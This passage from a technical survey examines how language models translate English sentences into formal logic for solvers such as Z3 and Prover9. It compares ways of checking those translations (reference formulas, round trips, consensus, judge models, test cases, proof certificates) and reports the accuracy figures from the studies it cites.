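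Problems arise when the wording varies within a text. Suppose the voting example read: "All members who have paid may vote. Ana belongs to the club and has settled her fee." A model might translate it like this:

```
∀x (Member(x) ∧ Paid(x) → MayVote(x))
BelongsToClub(ana)
SettledFee(ana)
```

Each formula is a fair translation of its own sentence, and the program runs. But the solver cannot connect BelongsToClub with Member or SettledFee with Paid, so it returns "unknown" for Ana. Much smaller differences have the same effect. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) notes that a solver treats *like* and *likes* as two unrelated predicates.

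Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, call this "symbol drift". They argue that existing benchmarks hide it by repeating the same expression for the same concept. They rewrote five datasets so that repeated concepts appeared in different words, and tested six combinations of dataset and solver. They also tried a method in which the model keeps a table of concepts while it translates and gives every expression for a concept the same symbol. These are the averages over the six combinations:

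| Correct answers (%) | Original wording | Varied wording | Varied wording, with concept table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.7 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 48.8 | 80.1 |

Human and AI raters scored the rewritten problems 4.2 to 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the logic, so imperfect rewriting may explain a small part of the lost accuracy. It does not explain most of the loss, because the concept table recovers most of that accuracy on the same texts. Simply instructing the models to use consistent symbols, with examples, brought no significant improvement.

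The varied wording greatly increased GPT-4's logical errors, but on most tasks it hardly changed how often the programs ran. A repair loop would therefore miss most of these errors. LogicalDeduction was the exception, because python-constraint requires the program to define every variable before using it. When GPT-4 introduced a second name for the same object, the solver often stopped with an error, which a loop could have returned to the model.

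Translation of mathematics into Lean shows the same contrast. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reworded theorems by fixed rules, such as replacing "if ... then" with "whenever". Most of the differences they found came from code that did not compile, often because it used a name that does not exist in Lean's mathematical library, such as SimpleGroup instead of IsSimpleGroup. When both versions compiled, they were nearly always equivalent, but with the four OpenAI models in the study, both compiled for only 7% to 21% of the pairs, which were probably the easier ones. A shared library turns many naming errors into visible failures. Logic problems about clubs and medals have no such library, so the model invents its own predicates and the solver accepts them all.

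Other results for mathematics give less assurance that translations preserve meaning. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tested two models and found that close paraphrases affected whether the output compiled and whether it kept the meaning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) counts a translation as fully correct only if it compiles and both the theorem and the proof match the original. On one set of competition problems, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored between 17.2% and 22.5%, depending on the style of the text. Rewording sometimes helped. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model, rose from 1.2% on the original texts to 12.7% on one of the reworded versions. A test with a single wording can therefore underestimate or overestimate a translator's accuracy.

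## Methods for checking a translation

A translation check takes a sentence and a formula, and accepts or rejects the formula as a faithful translation. Its false acceptance rate is the share of unfaithful translations it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of faithful ones it rejects. A check that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so neither rate is very informative alone. Both rates also depend on the ground truth, which is someone's judgment of which translations are faithful.

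### Comparison with a reference formula

If a person has already written a correct formula for the sentence, a solver can test whether that formula and the model's formula entail each other, which is called bidirectional entailment. The solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

Take the voting rule as the reference, with two candidates:

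```
Reference:    ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Paid(x) → MayVote(x))
Candidate 1:  ∀x (¬MayVote(x) → ¬(Member(x) ∧ Paid(x)))
Candidate 2:  ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x))
```

Candidate 1 looks different from the reference but passes. Candidate 2 fails because the solver finds a club where a member has not paid and may not vote. That club satisfies the reference but violates Candidate 2.

The test is unreliable when a model invents its own predicates, as models do for most logic problems. Suppose a model faithfully translates a rule as ∀x (ClubMember(x) ∧ FeePaid(x) → CanVote(x)). The solver cannot match the formula's predicate names to those in the reference, so the test rejects it. Someone could match the names by hand, but that is another translation that can go wrong. The alternative is to fix the vocabulary before writing any formulas. This prevents false rejections over names, but if the vocabulary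 has no symbol for payment, no formula can translate this rule faithfully.

Reference formulas can also be wrong. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for translating requirements into a logic of events over time, left 48.43% of its benchmark data out of the evaluation because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. A user's own document usually has no reference formulas.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system that produces references automatically. A linguistic analysis derives possible readings of the sentence as formulas, and the system certifies a candidate if it is equivalent to at least one of them. It has separate verdicts for "no equivalent reading found" and "inconclusive", so a user can tell a failed search from an unfinished one. The certification is sound only if the sentence allows every reading that the analysis derives.

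### Translation into English and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a check that needs no reference formula:

1. A language model translates the original sentence into a formula.
2. A separate call receives only the formula and translates it into English.
3. A third call receives only that English and translates it into a second formula.
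4. Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

Every call uses the same fixed vocabulary. The table shows four possible round trips for "All members who have paid may vote". It omits the "∀x" at the start of each formula.

| First formula | English from step 2 | Second formula | Z3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member ∨ Paid → MayVote | Members and people who have paid may vote. | Member ∧ Paid → MayVote | different |
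| Member ∧ Paid → MayVote | Only members who have paid may vote. | MayVote → Member ∧ Paid | different |
| Member → MayVote | All members may vote. | Member → MayVote | equivalent |
| Member ∧ Paid ↔ MayVote | All members who have paid may vote. | Member ∧ Paid ↔ MayVote | equivalent |

In the first row, the test catches a bad formula because step 3 takes the "and" literally. In the second row, it rejects a faithful formula because step 2 added "only".

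The third row is a false acceptance. Step 1 dropped the payment condition, and steps 2 and 3 translated the resulting formula into English and back without error. Neither of those steps receives the original sentence, so the test can catch a bad first formula only if one of them also introduces an error.

In the last row, the same misreading happens twice. The sign ↔ means "if and only if", so the model has translated "all members who have paid" as "all members who have paid, and nobody else". Step 2 leaves out "and nobody else", and step 3 adds it again. The English from step 2 is identical to the source, so a reader who compared the two sentences would not notice the error. If "Ben has not paid" were added to the text, the solver would answer "no" instead of the correct "unknown".

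#### Results on Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. When the formulas differed, a language model decided which step had gone wrong, and the system redid that step and any later ones, up to three times. Separately, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another compared each rule with its back-translation. A rule counted as "drifted" if this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. The counts below combine rules that passed the equivalence test with rules that failed it.

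| Rules and model | Passed before repair | Passed after repair | Drifted before repair | Drifted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 (150) | 67 | 128 | 18 | 15 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 (150) | 92 | 124 | 29 | 26 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 (77) | 48 | 66 | 22 | 21 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 (76) | 51 | 60 | 17 | 18 |
| Total (453) | 258 | 378 | 86 | 80 |

Passing the test is some evidence that a translation is faithful. Before repair, 15.1% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 24.1% of those that failed. After repair, the figures were 15.1% and 30.7%.

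The repairs seem to have improved agreement between the two formulas much more than they improved faithfulness to the rules' meaning. They added 120 passes but reduced the number of drifted rules by only 6. The loop stops as soon as the two formulas agree, and it can reach agreement by rewriting only the second. With Claude on the traffic rules, 55% of the diagnoses placed the error in the second formula. However, the drift measure is noisy, and a bad back-translation can make a faithful formula look drifted.

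One of the three researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without seeing Z3's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had a detail wrong, so most of the rejections in this sample were false alarms. The formalizations that passed were faithful more often, as expected, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. None of the 25 was seriously unfaithful, so the sample can't show how often a seriously unfaithful formalization would pass.

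*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that round trips do not always reliably show whether the first translation was correct. *claimcheck* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on hand-labelled Lean statements, in which a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and the competing method 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

### Agreement among several formalizations

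A system can also translate the same sentence several times and accept a formula only if enough of the translations are equivalent. This is stricter than LINC's method, which votes on the solver's answers and so counts two different formulas as agreeing if they happen to give the same answer.

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and checks each against the text. It first extracts a shared list of names. For each claim suited to formal logic, the model writes three formulas using those names, and Z3 tests them for equivalence. The system accepts a formula if at least two of the three are equivalent, and it also translates the formula back into English as a further check. If confidence is low, the model revises the formula, but the new version must entail the old one. This rule suits formulas that are too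 weak, but it would block the right correction to "members may vote", because adding the payment condition weakens that formula.

Singh and colleagues measure the accuracy of final answers against the benchmarks' labels, not whether the formulas are faithful. With GPT-OSS-120B, VERGE scored 84.7% on FOLIO and 91.7% on AR-LSAT. Removing the solver lowered these scores to 80.8% and 84.6%, but no reported variant removes only the agreement test. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the formulas' quality. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote formulas with valid syntax only about 30% of the time, compared with over 90% for the larger model, yet VERGE scored higher with it on FOLIO, at 89.2%. Singh and colleagues warn of "verified hallucinations", where the solver correctly verifies a formula that misstates the claim.

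#### Why agreement can mislead

The abstract of *VERGE* describes "multi-model consensus", but in the method section a single model writes all three formulas. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it looks. If a model misreads 10 in every 100 sentences through random, independent slips, all three translations will be wrong for only one sentence in 1,000. If the wording of those 10 sentences causes the errors, all three translations will repeat them, and requiring agreement will catch none.

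Real translation errors are probably a mixture of random and systematic ones. Repeating a translation removes the random errors, but the systematic ones recur each time, so the translations agree and the errors go undetected. Using different models should help, but they learn from similar text and may share a tendency to read "all" as "all and only". Translations can also share an error because they use the same vocabulary. If the list of names contains PaidMember but no separate symbols for membership and payment, none of the three formulas can express the two separately.

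### Amazon's redundant translations

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the AWS service that checks chatbot answers against company documents. The abstract reports more than 99% soundness. The detailed figures below come from a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues, who call the system ARc.

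ARc translates a policy document into rules once, in advance. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the vocabulary of those rules. A solver then counts how many translations support each claim. By default, there are three translations, and all of them must support a claim before ARc gives a verdict on it. ARc approves an answer as "valid" only if the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

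One translation can support another without the reverse being true. Suppose two models translate an answer as "if Ana is a member and has paid, she may vote", and a third translates it as "if Ana is a member, she may vote". All three translations support the first claim, because the second claim entails it. Only the third model's translation supports the second claim.

An and colleagues tested ARc three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. The correct answers came from human annotators of an existing dataset. An and colleagues made most of the incorrect ones by altering those answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing a "yes". They acknowledge that such changes may not resemble language models' mistakes. Nobody corrected the translated policies before the test.

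Soundness here means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which is looser than its meaning in logic. Precision is the share of approvals that are right. The "judges" in the table are language models that read the policy and the answer directly.

| Method | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
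| ARc, three of three agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| ARc, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| Three judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2 | 92.4 |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1 | 92.7 |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9 | 98.7 |

In its strictest setting, ARc failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. It wrongly approved 1.8% of the incorrect ones. Both error rates are for the whole system, so they reflect mistakes in the policy rules as well as in the translated answers.

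ARc's soundness is high largely because it rarely approves an answer, and a system that approved nothing would score 100%. About 1 in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong, compared with about 1 in 14 for the single judge with extended reasoning, which approved almost four times as many correct answers. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals, but also 148 correct ones.

The results also suggest that the translations share many of their errors. With one translation, ARc approved 4.8% of the incorrect answers. If three translations went wrong independently at that rate, all three would support approving about one in 9,000 incorrect answers. With three translations, ARc approved one in 56. Mistakes in the policy rules may be part of the reason, since they affect all three translations.

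An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval can do harm, while an unconfirmed answer can go to a human agent or back to the chatbot for revision. On policies from real businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. ARc itself checked the revised answers, so the increase does not show that every approved answer was correct.

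AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In the paper, however, the figure above 99% is soundness. In the same test, ARc's accuracy was 42.4%, and it detected 14.9% of the correct responses. This test does not support the advertised figure, which may come from another test. Customers can choose how much agreement to require, and AWS advises starting with a low threshold during development and raising it for production.

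### A second model as judge

A judge model checks whether the formula matches the original sentence. Because it reads the source, it can catch a dropped condition that a round-trip check would miss. Some systems make the comparison easier. Lean Workbook, a collection of formalized mathematics problems that *claimcheck* describes, translates each formula back into English and has a model check whether the two texts pose the same problem. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* describes a clause-by-clause check in both directions. If the formula means only "members may vote", this check should find that the source's condition "who have paid" has no counterpart in it.

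A judge can misread the text in the same way as the translator, and it can also reason badly. An and colleagues give an example about a park with a $50 entry fee, reduced by 25% in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. The total comes to $35.75, so a senior with $35.40 seems to be 35 cents short. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar if they accept a smaller discount of 25%. With $15 of credit, the total falls to about $35.34. Two Claude models judged the answer "No, $35.40 is not enough" to be valid. One did not calculate the price with credit, and the other wrongly assumed that it would be higher. ARc's solver found the combination that makes entry possible.

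The wording of the prompt can change a judge's verdict considerably. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to identify which of the three translation steps had failed. GPT-5.2 chose the first step in 84% of the traffic cases when prompted to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault, but in only 9% of the same cases when prompted to consider all three together. The two sets of verdicts cannot both be right. With Claude as the judge, the system agreed with the human reader on the faulty step in 7 of 11 cases. Kim and colleagues' judge missed some unfaithful formalizations, which is another reason not to treat a judge's verdict as ground truth.

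### Human review

People can review formulas without knowing logic if a program puts them into plain language. ARc does this with fixed templates such as "if ... then ...", so no language model can alter the meaning at this step. A reviewer who reads "if a person is a member, then that person may vote" can see that the payment condition is missing.

The main difficulty is volume. A 274-page policy document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Reading the rules one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. For example, an airline's policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage makes an exception for passengers who were refused boarding. ARc's translation stated both rules without linking them, so they contradicted each other for these passengers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and the conflict appeared only when a test question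 involved both.

An and colleagues had people correct the rules for this policy, which took several hours. They labelled the test answers by hand. After the corrections, ARc approved none of the 18 incorrect answers, down from 2, and 20 of the 44 correct ones, up from 11. About two thirds of the test cases were available during the corrections, and 18 incorrect answers are too few to establish a very low error rate. Still, both kinds of error fell, whereas requiring more translations to agree had reduced one and increased the other.

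A person has to answer some questions, whichever checking method is used. The airline offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. Comparing formulas cannot determine what the airline meant.

### Test cases

A reviewer can also check a formula by describing a situation, deciding what the answer should be, and comparing it with the solver's answer. A test case is useful only if a wrong formula would give a different answer from the correct one. For example, Ben's case reveals that the payment condition is missing, but Ana's does not. The next table shows three cases that together expose four wrong versions of the voting rule. The solver is open-world, and the question is always whether the person may vote.

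| Formula (without ∀x) | Member, has paid | Member, has not paid | Not a member, has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member ∧ Paid → MayVote (faithful) | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Member → MayVote | yes | **yes** | unknown |
| Member ∨ Paid → MayVote | yes | **yes** | **yes** |
| MayVote → Member ∧ Paid | **unknown** | **no** | **no** |
| Member ∧ Paid ↔ MayVote | yes | **no** | **no** |

The answers in bold differ from those of the faithful formula. The middle case reveals all four errors, including the "if and only if" reading that passed the round trip. Ben's original case would not have revealed that error, because the faithful formula and the "if and only if" formula both give "unknown" for him.

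Solvers can help to find such cases. Any situation in which two candidate formulas give different results can serve as a test case. *claimcheck* describes a system, ARTEMIS, that shows users examples on which the candidates differ, so that they can accept or reject them. ARc can generate test cases from the policy rules, and the solver establishes what the rules imply in each one. If a person expects a different result, the fault must be in the rules, whereas with test questions written in English, the fault could also be in the translation of the question.

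The expected answers are the ground truth, so they have to come from someone who knows what the text means. For example, if the club meant to exclude everyone else, the correct translation is the "if and only if" formula rather than the literal one.

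## What a solver's result proves

Even if the formulas are faithful to the text, the conclusion still has to follow from them. This is the easiest part of a reasoning path to verify, because a program can check it without interpreting any English. The check can still go wrong, often because of how the surrounding code calls the solver and reads its output.

### Satisfiability and entailment

A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if at least one situation makes all of them true, and *unsatisfiable* otherwise. According to *Basic Commands*, a guide to Z3, the solver returns "sat" or "unsat" when it can determine which, and "unknown" when it cannot.

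Premises entail a conclusion if adding its denial to them gives "unsat", and they contradict a statement if adding the statement itself does. For the four formulas of the voting example, the results are:

| Statement | Premises with the statement | Premises with its denial | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana may vote | sat | unsat | entailed |
| Ana may not vote | unsat | sat | contradicted |
| Ben may vote | sat | sat | open |

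### Certificates and checkers

A solver is a large program, and "unsat" on its own gives a user no way to check its work. A certificate does. To see how, take Ana's membership as given, so that the rule for her becomes "if she has paid, she may vote". In logic, this is the same as "she has not paid, or she may vote". Adding the fact that she has paid and the statement that she may vote gives three clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or":

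```
1.  ¬Paid ∨ MayVote
2.  Paid
3.  MayVote
```

These clauses are satisfiable, and the certificate is the assignment Paid = true, MayVote = true. A checker can verify the assignment without knowing how the solver found it, by putting the values into each clause and confirming that at least one part of the clause is true.

Replacing clause 3 with its denial, ¬MayVote, makes the clauses unsatisfiable. With two variables, a checker could try all four assignments, but every extra variable doubles the number, so solvers output a proof instead. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, describes LRAT, a proof format in which each new clause comes with the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it:

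```
4.  MayVote           from 2 and 1
5.  (empty clause)    from 4 and 3
```

To check line 4, that Ana may vote, the checker assumes that she may not. Clause 2 makes Paid true, which leaves clause 1 with no true part, so the assumption contradicts the clauses. Line 5 is the empty clause, which follows because clause 4 makes MayVote true and clause 3 makes it false. An empty clause has no part that could be true, so deriving it proves that the original clauses are unsatisfiable. In an LRAT file, with 1 for Paid and 2 for MayVote, the whole proof is `4 2 0 2 1 0` and `5 0 4 3 0`, where each zero ends a list.

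With a sound checker, nobody has to trust the solver, as Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. At worst, a bug in the solver produces a certificate that the checker rejects.

Proving that a statement is open takes two assignments, such as one in which Ben may vote and one in which he may not. The logic problem generator described in *Certify What You Plant* (2026) supplies such countermodels with every problem whose answer is "neutral", and a separate checker evaluates them without a solver. All 540 certificates in the paper's test passed, and the checker detected every deliberate change that made a certificate invalid. However, the checker relies on the rules of inference being correct, which was proved with the solver Z3.

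A certificate guarantees nothing about the English text. If a language model adds Paid(ben) without support from the text, the solver can output a valid proof that Ben may vote. If the file is read incorrectly, the checker may also verify a proof about a different formula. For mathematics, Szeider recommends writing the encoding in Lean and proving there that an "unsat" result implies the intended theorem. This can't be done for "All members who have paid may vote", because Lean has no formal version of the English sentence to compare with the formula.

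### Contradictory premises

If the premises contradict each other, every conclusion passes the entailment test, because the premises are unsatisfiable whatever a program adds to them. The resulting proofs are valid, so any checker will accept them.

A program must therefore test the premises alone before testing a conclusion. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a family of language models trained to use Z3, defines a conclusion as entailed if the premises are satisfiable and adding the conclusion's negation makes them unsatisfiable. If Z3 cannot decide whether the premises are satisfiable, the conclusion gets no status.

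Language models do produce contradictory premises, as GPT-5 sometimes did in Kim and colleagues' two-stage test. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a contradiction that is harder to notice, in a formalized theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The theorem's translation back into English was judged faithful, but two of its hypotheses contradicted each other. The paper's system now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it does not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a similar test, after which a language model tries to repair the axioms.

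Some solvers can also return an unsat core, which is a list of formulas that together produce an "unsat" result. In an example from cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial for a solver similar to Z3, the core consists of "all humans are mortal", "Socrates is human" and the denied conclusion, "Socrates is not mortal". If a core does not include the denied conclusion, the premises contradict each other. The premises may be contradictory even if the core does include it, because the solver may not have listed every conflict.

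### Why a system answers "unknown"

If extraction omits Paid(ana), the solver's results for Ana look like those for Ben, with one satisfying assignment for each possibility. Both assignments are correct certificates, since the formulas leave the question open. Only comparing the formulas with the text would reveal the missing premise.

A solver can also stop without reaching a result. *Visualizing Z3's proofs* explains that Z3 returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or memory, when its method is incomplete, or when the problem is unsolvable in general. Prover9 distinguishes some of these cases by exit code. According to its manual (2009), code 2 means that it ran out of things to do, code 3 that it reached the memory limit, and code 4 that it reached the time limit. A system that reports all three as "unknown" doesn't show whether the search finished or was interrupted. Even a finished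 search doesn't certify that the statement is open. For that, a system needs countermodels, which Mace4, a program distributed with Prover9, can search for.

Fan and colleagues give their language model a Z3 template whose program prints "Unknown" only if Z3 fails to decide between "sat" and "unsat". When the text leaves a question open, Z3 normally returns "sat", and the template takes the answer from whichever assignment Z3 found. A program that followed the template for Ben could print "yes" or "no", depending on which kind of club Z3 constructed. SymbolLKG's router sends most questions with an "unknown" option to Prover9, so fewer of them are exposed to this error.

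### Encoding the question

The solver's test also has to match the question. If the question asks what *could* be true, the program adds each option to the constraints separately and checks whether they can all be satisfied. If it asks what *must* be true, the program separately adds the negation of each option, and the right option is the one whose negation gives "unsat".

In the office problem, the law-school puzzle about the years in which a firm bought its computers and printers, only option B passes the test for "could be true". The solver also returns "sat" when the denial of B is added to the puzzle's constraints instead of B, so B does not have to be true. If the question had asked what must be true, none of the five options would have been right.

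The program that Fan and colleagues print for this problem calls the solver once:

```
s.add(option_A == (year_computer_2 == 1987))
...                                # the same for B, C, D and E
result = s.check()
```

The first line does not require option A to be true. It only makes `option_A` a name for the statement that the firm bought the computer in office 2 in 1987. The single check therefore tests whether any arrangement of years satisfies the constraints. With every condition in the text included, there are three such arrangements (C stands for computer, P for printer, and the number for the office):

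| C1 | P1 | C2 | P2 | C3 | P3 | C4 | P4 | Options that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 1988 | 1988 | 1987 | 1988 | 1987 | 1987 | B |
| 1988 | 1988 | 1988 | 1989 | 1987 | 1988 | 1987 | 1987 | B |
| 1988 | 1989 | 1989 | 1989 | 1987 | 1988 | 1987 | 1987 | none |

Z3 may return any of these. If it returns the arrangement with C2 = 1989, all five options are false, and a program that reads the answer from that assignment finds none. The following loop avoids the problem because it tests each option separately:

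```
for option in [option_A, option_B, option_C, option_D, option_E]:
    if s.check(option) == sat:
        print(option)
```

SymbolLKG may do something like this. Fan and colleagues print only a note in place of the code that judges the options, so their paper does not show how the system got from the constraints to an answer. A fully certified answer would consist of an assignment in which B holds and a proof that each of the other four options cannot hold.

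### "Deterministic proof traces"

Fan and colleagues write that their system provides "deterministic proof traces", and that its output is "a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment". Whether this is true depends on the solver.

Prover9 fits the description best. By default, it prints each proof it finds, according to its manual, and Ubuntu's *prooftrans* page describes a tool that converts these proofs for a separate checker called Ivy. Z3 returns a one-word result, and after "sat" a program can also retrieve the assignment. Z3 does not produce proofs by default, and a program can enable them only when it first sets up the solver, according to Z3 documentation hosted by Mintlify. Neither the printed template nor the office program enables them. Pyke's usual query returns the values for which a goal succeeds, without a proof.

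When SymbolLKG uses Z3 as the template directs, Z3 gives no proof for an "unsat" result. For a "sat" result it gives an assignment, which may not settle the question. "Deterministic" means only that the same input gives the same output, so a deterministic solver can repeat a wrong result. Fan and colleagues do not report checking any certificate with a separate program.

Other designs require the solver to return a certificate that can be checked. *ProofSketcher* (2026), which combines a language model with a proof checker, requires one from every solver call, and a small trusted checker verifies it.

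### Bugs in solvers

Researchers look for solver bugs by generating huge numbers of unusual formulas, a method called fuzzing. *Once4All* (2025) reports finding 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5 with about ten million formulas. Developers had confirmed 43 and fixed 40 when the paper appeared. Most were crashes, which a user would notice. In six others, the solver returned an assignment that did not satisfy the formula, and four were soundness bugs, where the solver returns the wrong verdict. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

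*Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reported 20 more bugs in each of the two solvers after a six-month campaign. One of its formulas simplifies to 12 = b × (a / 0.57936), where a and b are integers. This would make a × b equal to 6.95232, which is impossible because the product of two integers is an integer. Z3 returned "sat" with an invalid assignment. A checker that put the values back into the formula would have caught the error immediately. A false "unsat" is harder to catch because checking it requires a proof.

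### Checking proofs from Z3 and cvc5

For formulas made only of true-or-false variables, independent checking works even when the proofs are enormous. Szeider's tool checks an LRAT proof in Lean while the solver is still producing it. In one experiment, it checked 174 terabytes of proofs for a single geometry problem without storing them. On a smaller proof, it took about 15 times as much computing time as the fastest verified checker in the comparison, but it also produces a Lean theorem that other proofs can use. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to multiplication circuits. The tools that write the certificates can be faulty, but Lean produces no theorem if a step is invalid.

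Z3 and cvc5 also handle numbers, functions and "for all" statements, so their proofs need many more kinds of step. Z3's slides *Proofs for SMT* describe the option of adding facts from areas such as arithmetic to a proof as trusted assumptions, which then need separate justification. cvc5 has a proof format with more than 662 rules. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) supports about 200 of them and rebuilds cvc5's proofs in Lean, which then checks every step. The table compares Lean-SMT with Ethos, a faster checker that requires more trusted code, on problems from a solver competition.

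| Checker | Proofs from cvc5 | Proofs checked | Checked proofs without gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 (71%) | 14,099 (65%) |
| Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 (98%) | 18,018 (84%) |

The last column leaves out proofs in which cvc5 did not justify every step. Competition problems are hard, and Lean-SMT did much better on problems drawn from work in another proof assistant, where it checked 2,866 of cvc5's 2,868 proofs. It replayed 98% of the proofs in that set in less than a second each. SymbolLKG takes about two minutes per logic problem, so a check like this would add little to its running time. The office problem has only 6,561 possible arrangements, because each of its eight machines has three possible years, so a short program could try them all without a solver.

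Relying on a checked proof still requires some trust in the checker. *PICID* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, uses a checker called Carcara for proofs in another common format, Alethe. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is mature and much smaller than the program whose proofs it checks.

Certificates even make it reasonable to use a solver that nobody has reviewed. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver written entirely by an AI agent. A reference solver checks its assignments, and its "unsat" results come with Lean proofs. It covers only a small part of what Z3 does, since it handles only formulas about equality and functions that don't use "for all".

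### How much solver errors matter

Developers of these systems can reply that solver bugs matter little compared with translation errors, and the evidence mostly supports this. In the *Once4All* campaign, only 727 of the roughly ten million formulas triggered a bug, about one in 14,000, although they were designed to provoke errors. Most of the bugs affected only development versions of the solvers, and 11 involved new or solver-specific features that logic puzzles rarely need. By comparison, the five recent models that Canoğlu and Qara tested failed on more than a fifth of the FOLIO problems when translating them for Prover9.

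Ganguly and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they changed the language model and kept the same solver, Z3. Across 37 benchmarks, further training raised the accuracy of their smallest model from 85.6% to 97.0%. Their largest model reached 99.5%, so all sources of error together, including any bugs in Z3, caused wrong answers in only 0.5% of its attempts. Z3 could have been wrong more often than that, because the model writes the final answer itself and could be right despite a faulty solver result, and because some of the benchmarks test general knowledge more than logic.

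But few studies have looked for solver errors in these systems. Xu and colleagues used six categories of error, none of which covers wrong solver results, so they would have counted a wrong result as a semantic error.

The comparison also does not catch mistakes in the code that calls the solver. If a program reads the answer to the office problem from a single assignment, it may find no answer even when Z3 works correctly and every formula matches its sentence. Checking the certificate would not reveal the mistake, because the assignment does satisfy all the constraints.

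## From the solver's result to the answer the user reads

Huang and Deng divide the work of a language model and a solver into three steps: formalizing the question, deciding it, and narrating the result. A certificate covers only the deciding step. The user reads the narration, which may give an answer that no solver derived. The solver may never have run, a language model may have decided the question instead, or the model may have misreported a correct result.

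### Fallback answers

A system has to handle cases where the solver cannot run the model's code, and retrying does not always fix them. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* reports a test in which GPT-4o wrote Prolog programs for 1,319 maths word problems without first seeing an example program. After ten attempts, 80 problems still had no program that ran.

In such cases, Logic-LM falls back on the language model, which reasons through the original text step by step in words. Pan and colleagues count its answer as the system's answer. The algorithm in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "verifiable thinking chains", ends with the same fallback.

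These answers have no derivation behind them, but a single accuracy figure mixes them with the solver's:

```
overall accuracy = share that ran × accuracy of those
                 + share that failed × fallback accuracy
```

Pan and colleagues publish every quantity here except the last, so anyone can work it out. With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, the law-school puzzles, 32.6% of the programs ran before any repair, 60.0% of those gave the right answer, and overall accuracy was 43.04%:

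```
fallback accuracy = (43.04 − 0.326 × 60.0) / 0.674 ≈ 34.8%
```

The next table does the same for other cases, with the percentages converted into numbers of problems.

| Logic-LM, before repair | Right when the solver ran | Right by fallback | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 45 of 75 | 54 of 155 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 131 of 163 | 30 of 41 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | 473 of 594 | 5 of 6 | 79.7 |
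| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 15 of 26 | 44 of 204 | 25.5 |

On AR-LSAT, more than half of GPT-4's right answers and about three quarters of GPT-3.5's came from the fallback. On the other two datasets, ProntoQA and LogicalDeduction, all of GPT-4's programs ran, so the fallback was never used.

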